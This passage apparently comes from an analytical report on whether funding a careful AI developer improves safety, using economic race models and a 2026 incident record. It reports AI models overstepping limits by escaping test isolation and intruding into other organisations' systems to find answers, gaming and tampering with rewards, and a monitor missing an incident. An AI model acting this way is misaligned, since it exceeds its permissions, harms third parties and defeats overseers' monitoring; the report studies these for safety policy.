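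New money helps only slightly more. If a funder gives the careful developer in the first row 9 more units, that developer puts 7 into safety research and 2 into other work. The careless developer responds by moving 6 units out of safety research, so total spending on safety research rises by just 1. Reserving the grant for safety wouldn't help, because the careful developer could move some of its own safety money to other work.

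This result is much less worrying for hidden problems, because careless developers do little research on them that they could cut. The model also treats one company's research as a perfect replacement for another's, but a finding such as a reliable new test may make the rival's own work more productive. A company that copies a method also still has to test and monitor its own systems. This matters most under shared risk, when one badly tested system is enough to cause the catastrophe.

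### Less searching but more safety

The theory so far covers effort, but a careless developer's safety depends on results. In an earlier example, its own chance of finding a method fell from 40 to 20 percent, while a careful developer's publications gave it a separate 40 percent chance of getting one. The careless developer ends up safer if it would use a published method more than 62.5 percent of the time. If its own chance had fallen only to 30 percent, it would need to use one only about 36 percent of the time. So a funder who finds that careless developers have cut their safety research still has to find out how often they use published methods.

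Other developers can learn from a careful developer's findings only if it publishes them. It has some commercial reason to publish, because if one company's chatbot blackmailed a customer, buyers might lose confidence in all chatbots. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* similarly argues that an AI equivalent of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power plant, would damage the whole industry's reputation. If so, companies would share safety findings quite freely but fund too few of them. This reasoning is weaker for a method that visibly improves the product, such as one that stops a model from refusing harmless requests, because a company can win customers by keeping it secret. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety measures also advance capabilities, which makes sharing them riskier.

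The method must also be cheap enough to use, and it must work on the adopter's systems. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is little help if the model does most of its reasoning without writing it down.

In 2026 some findings passed between developers within weeks. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI published details of what had gone wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes simulated tests that drew on those details. Anthropic later released the full record of its most worrying incident so that others could study it. In both cases, developers shared evidence of a problem, which is easier to adopt than a fix because it doesn't require anyone to change a product.

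Lessons may also spread through outside testers. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to isolate the test environment, check that each task has a solution, state what the model may and may not do, and monitor it continuously. A testing company that works for several developers may find it easier to follow these rules for all of them, and the other developers would then benefit without doing anything.

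But useful findings often don't reach everyone who needs them. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) describe outside researchers who find a flaw and tell only one of the affected developers, or tell nobody because they lack legal protection. Longpre and Appel propose a standard report form and a central office that would pass each report to every affected company. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute announced a broader effort to work out voluntary shared practices with developers.

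A company can even fail to adopt its own methods. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the monitoring system OpenAI was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. OpenAI had already been monitoring much of its training and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. In a later experiment, adding the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the computers around it. OpenAI could have prevented much of the trouble without discovering anything new. A careless developer could likewise fail to apply published research, even with excellent access to it.

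### A safety rule that makes a product less safe

Crowding out can also happen when one company knows that another will have to make up for the safety work it skips. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. A regulator may set a minimum level of safety for either or both. The developer then does its safety work, the specialist adds more, and they share the revenue.

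A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a rule can backfire. Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product earns each company 2, and a company pays n² to add n units. Without a rule, each company adds 1 unit, because adding more would cost it more than the extra safety earned. The product then has 2 units of safety, and each company makes a profit of 4 − 1 = 3.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist's finished product to have at least 1.6 units of safety. The product already has 2. But if the developer stops doing safety work, the specialist has to add all 1.6 units itself. This costs the specialist 2.56 and earns it 3.2, so it stays in business. The developer also earns 3.2 and spends nothing, which is better than its earlier profit of 3, so it stops and the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.6. Without the law, stopping would have earned the developer only 2, because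 the specialist would have added only 1 unit to the unsafe system.

If the law also requires the developer to supply at least 1 unit, safety returns to 2. A strong enough rule on the specialist alone can also work, because the finished product must then be safer than before. According to Laufer and colleagues, weak rules on specialists can backfire in a wide range of settings where the developer would otherwise have done some safety work and the specialist would have made a profit. In an example with one developer and three specialists, two of the three products became less safe. Well-chosen rules for both companies can leave both better off, because each can then count on the other to do its share of the safety work.

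The model concerns a supplier and its customer, so its results don't carry over directly to rival developers. But it suggests that a careful developer should be wary of promising to bring the industry's research up to a fixed standard. In the example without a rule, the specialist adds 1 unit whatever the developer does, so the developer still has a reason to do its share. The developer loses that reason once a rule requires the specialist to fill any gap.

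### How failures bring care, and care brings fewer failures

In September 2026, some people who worry about catastrophe began to argue that funders had neglected how safety effort adjusts by itself. One part of the argument is commercial. A company spends on safety until another dollar there would earn no more than a dollar spent on capabilities. If a charity then pays for safety work that helps sell the product, the company can spend its own money on something else, probably capabilities. The charity has added roughly nothing, unless people who really care about safety do the work better than the staff the company would have chosen, for instance by noticing when a fix only hides a problem.

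The other part concerns warning signs, and would apply even if the charity paid for work that no company would have bought. A visible failure alarms companies, governments and the public, so they put more effort into safety. Failures then become rarer, the alarm fades, and effort falls again. This keeps effort near the level that seems right given the failures people see.

For example, suppose there would be 40 visible failures a year without any safety effort, each unit of effort prevents one failure, and developers make 3 units of effort for every failure that remains. They settle at 30 units and 10 failures. If a funder pays for 8 more units, developers cut their own effort to 24 units, and 8 failures remain. Total effort rises by only 2 units, to 32, so three quarters of the funder's contribution has replaced developers' effort. If developers made only 1 unit of effort for each remaining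 failure, half of the contribution would replace their effort. The argument that preventing warning signs may be mostly useless therefore depends on developers responding strongly to each failure, and nobody has measured how strongly they respond.

The argument doesn't apply to work that leaves the number of visible failures unchanged. If the funder in the example spent the 8 units on a problem that causes no visible failures, developers would still put in 30 units of effort, for a total of 38. Research on aligning far more capable systems could be like this, as could research on how countries might check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. Political advocacy could even make a warning sign more valuable, because governments would already have plans when it came. Technology companies would probably respond by lobbying more, though this would at least cost them money.

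People who make this argument accept that the adjustment is slow and uneven. Early problems may go unnoticed until a sudden, large failure, and governments may then do too little or too much. The effort that seems adequate may also be far too small, since people won't be alarmed by faults that a system hides from them. And the process stops working once a system is powerful enough to take over, because nobody would be able to respond to that failure.

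Some draw the stronger conclusion that preventing warning signs today could be slightly harmful. If developers will still be too careless when the first system capable of taking over arrives, a frightening but limited failure beforehand might persuade governments to stop them. On this view, researchers should develop ways of containing AI systems now, but developers should wait to use these methods until systems could otherwise take over. This seems unwise to me, because developers would have to notice in time that systems had reached that point. Introducing containment a month early would lose only some warning signs and would prevent some damage to other people's computers, whereas a developer that introduces it a month late may not get to correct the mistake.

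### Safety work that postpones a failure

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety work can do harm even if nobody reacts to failures. They compare AI to a climber who is bound to fall. Chalk would improve her grip, but she would then climb higher before falling and might die instead of breaking a few bones.

The argument depends on four assumptions: that a serious AI failure is coming whatever anyone does, that it can be expected to do more harm if AI is more capable by then, that safety work postpones it until AI is more capable, and that nobody should act in a way they expect to make matters worse. A serious failure here means one that kills at least 10,000 people. The argument doesn't apply to routine precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, which don't lead to more dangerous instruments later.

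Most people would reject the first assumption, and the conclusion depends on it. Suppose a failure would do 4 units of harm without a safety measure and 10 with one, because the failure would come later. If the failure is certain either way, the measure adds 6 units of harm. But if the measure has a 70 percent chance of preventing the failure forever, the expected harm with it is 3 units, so the measure is worth having. The measure reduces expected harm whenever that chance is above 60 percent.

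Cappelen and colleagues doubt the reply that safety may improve faster than the danger grows, because safety depends on fallible people and equipment, each step closer to perfection is harder than the last, and things would sometimes go wrong even if safety kept pace with danger. They think measures that limit the damage from a failure face many of the same difficulties, but accept that a measure that both prevents failures and limits their damage could be worthwhile.

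Cappelen and colleagues answer three other replies. The first is that AI might do enough good before the first failure to make up for the harm, and they answer that these benefits are very uncertain. The second is that smaller disasters might be worth preventing even if a great one is coming anyway. They answer that preventing small disasters may bring the great one forward by attracting investment. The third is that people might learn from the first failure. They answer that their reasoning applies again to each new failure, but this is weak, because if people have learned something, the next attempt starts with more knowledge than the last. Their better answer is that lessons may spread too slowly to keep up with AI.

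In one version of the learning reply, people learn more from a larger failure, so learning is a reason to postpone failure. In the thermostat argument, learning is instead a reason not to prevent small failures. Which is right depends on how much developers learn from failures that hurt few people or nobody, several of which happened in 2026.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity abilities with reduced safeguards. The models were supposed to be isolated from the internet, and mostly from one another. Without being told to, they got around both restrictions, cooperated, and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. Most of the tasks they discussed with one another were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some agents objected and refused to take part. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot"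 for itself and the world.

One of OpenAI's teams had already noticed some of the same behaviour in late May. In early July the models' activity caused an internal system to fail. Security staff repaired it and allowed the tests to resume, but the leaders who handled the problem didn't know how much the models had been communicating. When only the team that sees a warning sign knows about it, the rest of the company learns little from it and rival developers learn nothing.

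*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the disclosures that followed. Anthropic first reported three incidents and added a fourth in a later assessment.

| Developer | Where its models intruded | When it became public | What led to this |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | 21 July | an alert and an internal investigation |
| Anthropic | three organisations | 30 July | a search that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted |
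| Meta | one company | 5 August | a statement by Meta |
| Anthropic | further organisations, in January | September | a second look at its records |
| Google | three companies, in May | 18 September | a newspaper's inquiry |
| OpenAI | an Australian government website | 24 September | an announcement by the prime minister |

The intrusions at Anthropic, Meta and Google also took place during cybersecurity tests. Irregular, a testing company that ran the tests at Meta and Google, told reporters that the Meta case involved the same problem with a test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Anthropic's models first got out in January, but Anthropic didn't find that incident until August. If somebody had noticed then and told the other developers, they could have checked their own tests months before Google's models broke into three companies in May.

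These disclosures probably show only part of what happened. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. The number of warning signs that become public evidently depends on how hard people look as well as how often systems fail. A careful developer that searches its records may therefore disclose more warning signs than a careless one with worse systems.

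### What the affected developers changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, moved staff to safety and security, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It isolated its test environments more thoroughly and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to all training and testing in which its stronger models use software tools. It also began rewarding models for stopping when a task is broken or impossible. Some of the work was slowly resuming by late August. On 26 September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after finding that its agents had interacted with American government websites in unexpected ways. Two days later, it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

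Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models until it had new protections, briefly stopped its own tests, and paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape from a test and alerts a person. It also agreed to an independent investigation by METR and added tests modelled on the incidents to its pre-release checks.

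Some of Anthropic's effort came before the summer's incidents, so they can't have caused it. In February it discarded three days of training after a model began to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than a tenth of them, and it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted the investigation that uncovered Anthropic's own incidents. This is the best evidence from 2026 that one developer's failure can lead another to take more care.

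Some of the new work went beyond patching the holes the models had used. Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, to test whether cheating in training could lead to behaviour like that in the incidents. In simulations, the model attacked other organisations' systems to complete its tasks and was willing to tamper with its own rewards. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. So visible failures led researchers to investigate a cause that customers might never have noticed, which the simple thermostat argument would not predict.

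The incidents also suggest that developers respond more to real failures than to reports. In documents that accompanied earlier models, Anthropic had already described milder forms of the same two faults, explaining away inconvenient evidence and taking reckless steps to finish a task. The pauses and the new monitor came only after models had broken into real systems. This partly supports the thermostat argument, because it suggests that a good paper from a careful developer can't fully replace an accident that no longer happens. But the incidents were more severe than anything in those documents, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

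More care may not prevent the next failure of this kind. When Anthropic recreated its worst incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reviews records afterwards, would not have flagged the original incident, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the events as not real.

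Ortutay's timeline records disclosures but no pauses for Meta and Google. The evidence that failures lead to greater care therefore comes mainly from two other developers, both describing their own changes.

### Developers that reported no incident

If warning signs spread care through the industry, developers without an incident should have changed too. Their leaders did start speaking differently. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, was among those who called for a slowdown. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, welcomed calls from company heads to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and linked to posts by Musk and Microsoft's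 Satya Nadella. Neither xAI nor Microsoft is among the developers in Ortutay's timeline.

Some companies made promises, which went somewhat further than posts. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in a voluntary agreement at the White House that includes internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. The government was considering whether to make it binding. But none of this shows that xAI or Microsoft changed how it trained or tested any model. The open letter's signatories asked for evaluators who control what they publish and whose pay doesn't depend on what they find, which suggests that much was still missing.

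The incidents also weren't the only reason for the change in tone. On 17 July, four days before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face incident, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulating AI. The plan by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind led to talks about an industry body that would test models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) links the September statements to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI threatened humanity. It also says that acting on the statements would be hard because companies compete at home and abroad, want profits, and faced opposition from President Trump.

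The incidents may have made people more willing to listen to that researcher, but nobody can separate the two effects from the dates alone. It is also too early to test the other half of the thermostat argument, that effort falls again once failures become rare, because there hasn't been a long period with few failures.

### What a lost warning sign would cost

The answer to the original question depends on how much a grant to a careful developer lowers p_u, the careless developers' chance of a safe system, by preventing warning signs. In the running example, a fall in p_u of about 0.13 would cancel the grant's direct benefit. If a timely warning sign would raise p_u by 0.2, the grant would have to reduce the probability of that warning by about 67 percentage points to cause such a fall. If the warning would raise p_u by only 0.1, even preventing it altogether would not cancel the benefit.

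A reduction of 67 points seems implausible if the careful developer prevents only its own failures. Four companies had incidents in 2026, so a perfect record at any one of them would still have left the incidents at the other three. A safety method that every developer adopts could remove many more warning signs, but if it works, it also makes the careless developers safer. The grant would do the most damage if it paid for a method that stops the visible failures without fixing their cause, because careless developers would have good reason to adopt it and nobody would notice the remaining problem.

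A careful developer can avoid some of this loss by publishing its near misses in enough detail for rivals to run the same tests. Anthropic was able to run such tests using OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident.

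## Predicting how rivals respond to a stronger careful developer

A careful developer that shares what went wrong can make its rivals safer. But a grant may also make it a faster competitor, and its rivals may cut back on testing to keep up. Nobody has measured how much AI companies cut safety work when a competitor gets stronger. Most of the evidence comes from formal models, which disagree on some important points, and from one experiment.

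### Why a stronger rival can mean less testing

Suppose a careless developer can test its system fully or cut the testing short. Full testing gives it a speed of 8 and a 70 percent chance that its system is safe, while short testing gives it a speed of 10 and a 60 percent chance. Its only competitor is a careful developer, and each developer's chance of winning is proportional to its speed. The careless developer wants to win with a system that doesn't cause a catastrophe.

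If the careful developer's speed is 10, short testing raises the careless developer's chance of winning from 8/18 to 10/20, an increase of an eighth. This doesn't make up for losing a seventh of its chance of a safe system, so the careless developer tests fully. If a grant raises the careful developer's speed to 30, short testing raises the careless developer's chance of winning from 8/38 to 10/40. This increase of nearly a fifth outweighs the loss of safety, so the careless developer shortens its testing. Extra speed helps less against the slower rival because the careless developer already has a good chance of winning.

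The table assumes winner-only risk and gives the careful developer's system an 80 percent chance of being safe.

| Careful developer's speed | Careless developer's choice | Careful developer wins | Safe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | full testing | 56% | 75.6% |
| 15 | full testing | 65% | 76.5% |
| 25 | short testing | 71% | 74.3% |
| 30 | short testing | 75% | 75.0% |
| 90 | short testing | 90% | 78.0% |

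A small grant helps, a medium one harms, and a very large one helps again because the careless developer hardly ever wins. A developer that could adjust its testing gradually would not produce such a sudden drop. Under shared risk, where both systems have to be safe, the chance of a safe outcome falls from 56 to 48 percent once the careless developer cuts its testing. A larger grant doesn't restore that chance unless the careful developer also becomes safer or the careless one gives up.

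All this assumes that the careful developer uses at least some of the grant to go faster. If it spent the whole grant on safety and went no faster, the careless developer would have no new reason to hurry.

In *Racing to the precipice*, a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The danger can also increase when teams know more about each other.

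### A race for computing power

In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a funder can lower the price of computing power for one developer or for all of them. The amounts X_p that a developer spends on performance and X_s on safety produce

p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ).

Here p is performance, and s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80 percent chance of no disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer is at safety and performance, and α and β measure how quickly they grow with computing power.

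The exponent θ measures how performance affects safety. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer spends more on safety to compensate. If θ is 0, performance does not affect safety. If θ is negative, better performance makes the system safer.

A developer that doubles both kinds of spending multiplies its odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the developer starts with an 80 percent chance of a safe system. Doubling its spending raises that chance to 83 percent if θ is 0.5, leaves it unchanged if θ is 1, and lowers it to 74 percent if θ is 2. More computing power therefore makes the system less safe when θ > α/β, even though the developer has doubled its safety spending.

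The same condition applies when two identical developers race. A higher price of computing power makes a safe outcome more likely if θ > α/β and less likely if θ < α/β.

Nobody knows which case describes AI. Many studies have measured how performance grows with computing power, but far fewer have measured how safety does. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that helpful and harmless language models improve similarly as they get larger. This is some evidence about problems customers notice, but little about hidden ones, where θ could be quite different.

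In the model, each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner collects a prize if there is no disaster, and a disaster costs each developer an amount d. Developers therefore value safety only because a disaster would cost them money. The paper acknowledges that a developer that cared purely about safety would behave differently. The results may therefore be too pessimistic about a careful developer whose leaders would rather lose than take a large risk.

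### Which developer to subsidise

A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a safe outcome almost certain, even if that developer isn't the more careful one. Unless θ is low, safety may fall at first as the price drops for that developer alone, before it rises. This happens under both winner-only risk and shared risk.

This result assumes that the prize stays the same size however good the winning system is. If developers also benefit from having better AI sooner, the result no longer strictly holds, because even a developer without serious competitors has a reason to use its advantage to improve performance. Real companies are probably closer to this case, since they can charge more for a better system. A company that is far ahead might therefore still keep improving performance, as the lone developer does in Trammell's model of risk compensation.

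The effect of a smaller subsidy depends on whether it goes to the more or the less productive developer. Jensen and colleagues also consider two developers, one of which gets twice as much performance from the same computing power, and a funder who can halve the price for either. Under shared risk, it is better to help the less productive developer if θ is low and the more productive one if θ is high. Under winner-only risk, it is better to help the more productive one whenever θ is above −1. At the highest values of θ in their example, subsidising neither developer is safest.

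When θ is high, two evenly matched developers each have a strong reason to cut corners. A subsidy that widens the gap between them weakens that reason somewhat for the leader. A funder should worry more about helping a careful developer that is slightly behind than one that is already ahead, because closing the gap strengthens the reason to cut corners again.

In this model, careful and careless developers differ in their beliefs about A. In the main example, A is 10 for both. The careful developer knows this, while the careless one believes A is higher. Helping the careful developer is reliably safer only if the careless one overestimates A by enough, and only under winner-only risk. If the overestimate is moderate, helping the careless developer may be safer.

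Even that result compares only two ways of spending the money. A funder can also decide not to spend it, and a subsidy that is better than helping a careless competitor may still be worse than no subsidy.

The conclusion changes again if being careful means fearing disaster more. Jensen and colleagues model this in an appendix by giving the careful developer a higher d. Under shared risk, subsidising the more fearful developer is worse than subsidising its competitor when θ is low. When θ is higher, the answer depends on the other settings. In one example, one developer's d is twice the other's, and subsidising the *less* fearful developer is safer at every value of θ they tried. When they made safety research ten times as productive and performance research half as productive, subsidising the more fearful developer became safer at high values of θ. The results under winner-only risk are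 similarly mixed.

The less fearful developer gives up more safety than its fearful competitor when it falls behind, so relieving the competitive pressure on it can improve its behaviour a lot.

Jensen and colleagues checked all these claims numerically rather than proving them. They accepted a claim if it held at every value they tested, so an untested combination could still be an exception. The developers in the model choose only once, at the same time and with full knowledge of each other's situation, so the model can't show how quickly a real company would notice a rival's grant and react.

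### How racing uses up safety gains

Gan uses a model in which safety knowledge takes time to build up. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each decide how much of their computing power to put into capability research. Developers who go slower have more time to learn about safety before reaching each new level of capability, but they also spend longer at each level.

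In Gan's model, the period lasts 18 months when the developers race and 69 months under a common rule that sets the same research share for all of them. The 18 months is an assumption, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at that speed. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, then adjusts how much a head start helps a developer win so that they would choose that share. The model shows what would follow if real companies raced this fast, but not whether they do.

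The 69 months is a result of the model. The common rule maximises the developers' joint payoff and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent. But it allows them to put only 0.06 percent of their computing power into capability research, which nearly stops that research. If the rule can delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the period lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent.

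The difference comes from what each developer demands in return for waiting. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period into a total H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it would lower H by at least

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π.

N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate, the cost of waiting for future profits. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner. With three developers, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the sum is 0.0075 + 0.075, or about 0.083. Under a common rule, waiting a month is worthwhile if it lowers H by only 0.0025, because nobody loses ground to a rival.

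If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers that chance to 3.8 percent, and a racing developer requires about seven times as much from each month of delay as the common rule does, compared with 33 times in the previous case. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, or the period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes the assumed research share a stable choice.

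Gan then raises the share of computing power that every developer must spend on safety.

| Safety share | Capability research when racing | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% |

Spending five times as much on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 21 percentage points, because the developers take computing power away from customers and race faster. With the same safety share under a common rule, the chance would be 4.1 percent.

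Something similar happens when safety research becomes more productive, as it might if a careful developer published a good new method.

| Productivity of safety research | Catastrophe if speed stays the same | Catastrophe after developers speed up | Part of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 75.0% | 75.0% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63.0% | 66.1% | about a quarter |
| 1.5 times | 51.1% | 59.1% | about a third |
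| 2 times | 31.6% | 44.0% | just under 30% |

Faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain, which is an example of risk compensation. Gan fixes the share of computing power each developer spends on safety and lets developers change only their speed, so the model can't show whether they would also cut their safety work. The result is still mildly encouraging about published safety methods, because most of the gain remains. In Trammell's model of a single developer, risk compensation could cancel all of it.

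### When one developer slows down

Gan also calculates what would happen if only one of the three developers restrained itself by adopting the common rule's research share. Its two rivals would reduce their shares from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent. This is 27 percent of the improvement expected if the rule bound all three.

Most of that improvement comes from the restrained developer itself. In the model, the industry's H is the average of the three developers' totals, so the chance of catastrophe would have been about 61 percent even if the rivals had not reacted. Their slowing down lowers it by another 4 points. Rivals slow down less when the promise is less extreme. If the restrained developer puts 10 percent of its computing power into capability research, they still put in 46 percent of theirs.

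Whether rivals slow down in response to slight restraint depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer keeps whether it wins or not, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main example, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, so slight restraint has no effect on rivals, although large restraint does slow them.

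These results are about a developer that gives up ground to its rivals. A grant that makes a careful developer faster takes ground from them instead, and this part of Gan's model gives no reason to expect that they would slow down in response. It therefore matters a great deal whether the careful developer uses the money to pay for long delays it could not otherwise afford or to release a stronger system before anyone else.

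In Gan's model, the race would also slow if all developers published their *capability* findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research, so they would choose the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, publication takes time, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what others publish. A careful developer that did this alone would mostly help its competitors go faster.

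### Adding another developer

A funder may help found a new careful developer instead of expanding an existing one, which adds a competitor. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing developers, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. The developers in the model are identical, so these figures don't account for any extra care a new one might take.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that dividing the industry's resources among more firms leads them to spend more on speed and less on safety. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect building AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three researchers work, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try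 to win.

In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI closer. They can also make the outcome safer when there are few firms, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. This is somewhat reassuring for a funder who expects only two or three serious competitors, though the result is about firms in general having more resources, and a grant to a careful developer also changes the balance between them.

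An earlier paper by one of the same researchers, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), reaches the opposite conclusion about numbers. In its model, each player decides how many restrictions to put on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but everyone dies if any player loosens them past some unknown point, so the danger depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions.

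In every stable outcome with definite choices, all players are equally strict. A player stricter than the loosest one could relax its restrictions a little and become more likely to win, without adding danger. The careful players therefore relax until they match the others. How strict they can all remain depends only on the player that values winning most.

If this happened, p_c in the sum at the start of this report would fall to meet p_u, and a grant to a careful developer would have no direct gain. But this result depends on the assumption that a careful developer's restraint protects nobody while a more reckless developer exists. If each developer adds some danger of its own, as in Gan's model, restraint by one of them is always worth something. A developer that placed no value on winning would also have no reason to relax its restraint.

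Polborn gives an example in which danger rises steadily as restrictions loosen. The chance of catastrophe in the safest stable outcome is

1 / (1 + N²·(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)·α·π)).

Here π is the value of winning to the most reckless player, on a scale where everyone dying is a loss of 1, and α measures how strongly an advantage decides the contest. If a player's technology is 10 percent stronger than a rival's, its odds of beating that rival are about 1.3 to 1 when α is 3 and about 17 to 1 when α is 30. The table shows the chance of catastrophe when π is 0.1.

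| Players | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6% | 39% |
| 5 | 4% | 32% |

When a small advantage is enough to win, two players accept a 42 percent chance of catastrophe, even though winning is worth only a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe. Two players are the worst case, because a small advantage is less likely to be enough against more rivals. The model also treats death as equally bad for a player however many others die. In Gan's model, by contrast, each added developer counts a smaller fraction of the danger it creates. The models' predictions therefore differ partly because of different assumptions about what developers think they would lose.

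### What people did when they fell behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) gives some evidence about how people behave in a race. In the experiment, 338 participants played in pairs, each acting as a company. In every round, a participant could choose safe development and move one step, or choose unsafe development, move one and a half steps and receive a higher immediate payment. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The participant who was ahead at the end won a prize, but could then lose everything. The probability of that loss depended on how often they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

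The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The findings about falling behind come from a later, exploratory analysis of the data.

The clearest pattern was that people followed their opponents. After an opponent made an unsafe choice, a participant's odds of making one in the next round were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high as after a safe choice. Falling behind had a weaker effect. When both had just chosen safe development, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was only just statistically significant, and in one version of the analysis it wasn't significant. Among participants who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe opponent,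 being further ahead raised the odds of an unsafe choice.

The experiment is therefore better evidence that carelessness spreads between competitors than it is for the claim in the paper's title. However, participants risked only their own winnings and could not cause a disaster for anyone else. Their choices also depended on what had happened earlier in the game, so the analysis can't show that an opponent's choice caused a participant's next one.

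### The case for a race to the top

If people copy a careless opponent, they may also copy a careful one. Anthropic's leaders, among others, call this a "race to the top". On this view, a successful careful developer shows customers and regulators what is possible, and its rivals have to improve to keep up. A rich careful developer would influence rivals more than a poor one, since they are unlikely to copy a company that is losing.

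Some models support part of this argument. According to UChicago Harris, if one company in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues can convincingly commit to going more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can be better off. A government project that put safety before speed could also make private companies more cautious. Polborn's model can have several stable outcomes, including one in which everybody is as reckless as possible. If players move in turn, only the safest outcome remains, so a careful developer that visibly acts first could help the others avoid a worse outcome. It still couldn't make them safer than the most reckless player would accept.

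*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* points out that a lead can also help, because a company that is far ahead in a race with no finishing line has less reason to give up safety for speed. Companies are also more likely to cooperate on safety when they trust each other, gain a lot if everyone cooperates, lose a lot if nobody does, risk little by going first, and gain little by cheating. A careful developer could improve some of these conditions, for example by letting outsiders check that it keeps its promises.

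The part of the argument that relies on customers is weak for problems that customers cannot see. A careful developer may raise the standard of ordinary reliability across the industry while its rivals continue to ignore rarer and more serious dangers.

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The order suggests that one company's policy can encourage others to publish their own, though governments were asking for such policies at the same time and the other companies may already have been preparing theirs. Publishing a policy also doesn't show that a company tests its systems more thoroughly. Companies' attention to rivals can spread bad practice too. When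 OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

A funder could try to get rivals to slow down by attaching conditions to a careful developer's grant. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which developers get cheaper computing power in return for a promised level of safety. If the careful developer accepted public limits on its speed as a condition of the money, it would be making the sort of commitment that leads rivals to slow down in some of these models. Without conditions, it could use the same amount to go faster.

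### The White House Accord

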